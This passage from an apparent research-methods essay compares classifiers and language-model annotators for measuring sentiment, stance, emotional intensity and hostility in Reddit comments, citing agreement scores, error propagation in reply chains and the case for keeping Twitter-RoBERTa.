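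Oded's main reason for the third step is that a small model stays the same and costs less than $0.25 per 1,000 comments. In Lee and colleagues' test, Gemini Flash Lite also cost less than that, so the price argument has weakened, but the stability argument still holds.

*Predicting stock prices with ChatGPT-annotated Reddit sentiment* (2025) used Reddit posts labelled by ChatGPT to retrain a RoBERTa model built for formal financial documents. A model retrained this way can copy ChatGPT's mistakes. If ChatGPT labels "Blessed by the 14 again" as praise, the retrained model will learn to do so too.

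Oded's measure mislabelled 13% of pro-Israel comments as pro-Palestinian, but only 6.5% of pro-Palestinian comments as pro-Israel. It also put 69% of all comments in the undefined class, which mixes off-topic remarks with unclear ones. All the scores compare the models with one annotator's labels, and the models saw no thread context.

Still, the separate measures showed differences that the nearly equal sentiment averages did not. Average toxicity was 0.71 for pro-Palestinian comments and 0.67 for pro-Israel ones, and average emotional intensity was 0.74 and 0.69, respectively. These gaps are small on scales from 0 to 1. Each extra measure also has its own errors and needs separate testing, but Oded did not check the toxicity and emotion classifiers against human labels for these comments.

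A very large dataset does not make up for a weak measure. Ahmed, Nepal and Kautz (2026, *Hidden in Plain Sight*) used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B to label stances on twelve health themes, such as vaccines and fluoride, in 18.1 million Reddit comments. On 1,000 hand-labelled posts and comments, the model's macro F1 for stance was 0.61, while two people agreed well on a subset of 100 (kappa 0.75). They also dropped texts of three words or fewer, and they warn that their keyword search may miss replies such as "same here", whose stance depends on the post or comment they answer.

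*The Infrastructure Divide* (November 2026), a study of how Reddit users see data centres, compared each of its models with two experts separately. The experts wrote the rules for the prompt, and each labelled posts from a set of 300. Separate comparisons can show whether a model follows one expert's judgment more closely than the other's. But because the experts wrote the rules themselves, the test does not show whether other readers would apply them the same way.

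### Stance towards the parent comment

*TruthStance* (2026), a dataset from the social network Truth Social, is better suited to short replies. It labels each reply as in favour of, opposed to or neutral towards the claim in its immediate parent. Two coders agreed well on this (kappa 0.76), and a language model then labelled about 108,000 more comments. With such labels, "This" becomes agreement, and a researcher can work out what its author thinks of the bus timetable:

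$$s_{reply} = r \times s_{parent}$$

Here *s* is the stance towards the timetable, +1 for and −1 against, and *r* is +1 if the reply agrees with its parent and −1 if it disagrees. Replying "This" to a complaint gives +1 × −1 = −1, so the reply's author opposes the timetable. Replying "No, it's an improvement" gives −1 × −1 = +1.

The method has limits because someone who objects to an exaggerated complaint may still dislike the timetable, and a reply to a neutral comment has no stance to inherit. Errors also accumulate with each reply. If the first comment's stance is known and each later label of agreement or disagreement is independently right 85% of the time, the calculated stance of the third reply in a chain is right only 67% of the time.

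### Measuring emotion, hostility and information

An emotion label does not show how strong the emotion is. Fabozzi, Kim and Goetzmann (2026), in *Beyond Sentiment Classification*, had two people rate 1,177 short phrases from 0 to 100 on scales such as anger. They compared these ratings with several models' scores, using a measure of agreement that is 1 only if the two sets of numbers match exactly. Agreement for anger was 0.23 for a popular RoBERTa classifier trained on GoEmotions, 0.65 for GPT-4, and 0.80 for the open model Mistral-24B after fine-tuning.

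The GoEmotions model was at a disadvantage because its developers built it to detect emotions, not to rate their intensity, which is a good reason not to use its probabilities as an intensity scale. The fine-tuned model learned from only 706 phrases, so a moderately sized project could attempt the same. However, ChatGPT wrote all the phrases, and real Reddit comments are probably harder.

Measuring hostility requires labels that record whom a comment attacks and whether it does so openly or through condescension, neither of which Oded's toxicity score records. Coders also need to see the parent comment.

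Information is perhaps the easiest of these measures to add. Lee and colleagues, for example, used a class for comments that correct a false claim, and their RoBERTa model found corrections (F1 0.71) more reliably than belief (0.52). They suggest that people who correct a claim tend to cite evidence or contradict it directly, which gives the model clearer clues. In the bus thread, a similar class would include "That's the timetable for last year".

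### The case for keeping Twitter-RoBERTa

Twitter-RoBERTa is free and fast, needs no prompt and gives the same labels every time. In Lee and colleagues' test, a RoBERTa model of the same size took 0.007 seconds per comment, so it could label 2.7 million comments in just over five hours on one graphics processor. Other researchers can rerun a Twitter-RoBERTa analysis years later without asking a company for access.

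A model trained on tweets may be sufficient, without retraining, for roughly dividing comments into negative and positive. *What Users Think of Generative AI* acknowledges that app reviews differ from tweets, so it includes a manual check. Readers can use that check to recalculate the total, and the published negative share holds up well. A researcher with mostly full-length comments, a large difference to explain and a few hundred human labels could reasonably take the same approach on Reddit.

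The evidence from Reddit is less encouraging. Cardiff's ready-made models matched human labels on about two thirds of comments or posts in both the LGBTQ+ subreddits and Sharma and Sirts's everyday posts. Retraining clearly improved the result in the LGBTQ+ study. None of the Reddit studies discussed here compares Twitter-RoBERTa with a language model given a full codebook on the same comments, so the size of the language model's advantage is unknown. The health-community result suggests it could be large.

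Studies that use the same model are also less comparable than they seem, because the model's errors may differ between forums. Two teams can compare their totals only after checking the model's errors in both studies.

A retrained copy of Twitter-RoBERTa runs as fast as the original and, like the original, does not change over time. It is also free to use once people have labelled the comments for retraining. The original's remaining advantage is that many earlier studies used it. A researcher who wants to compare results with those studies can run both versions and test them on the same human labels, which adds a few hours of computing but no extra labelling.
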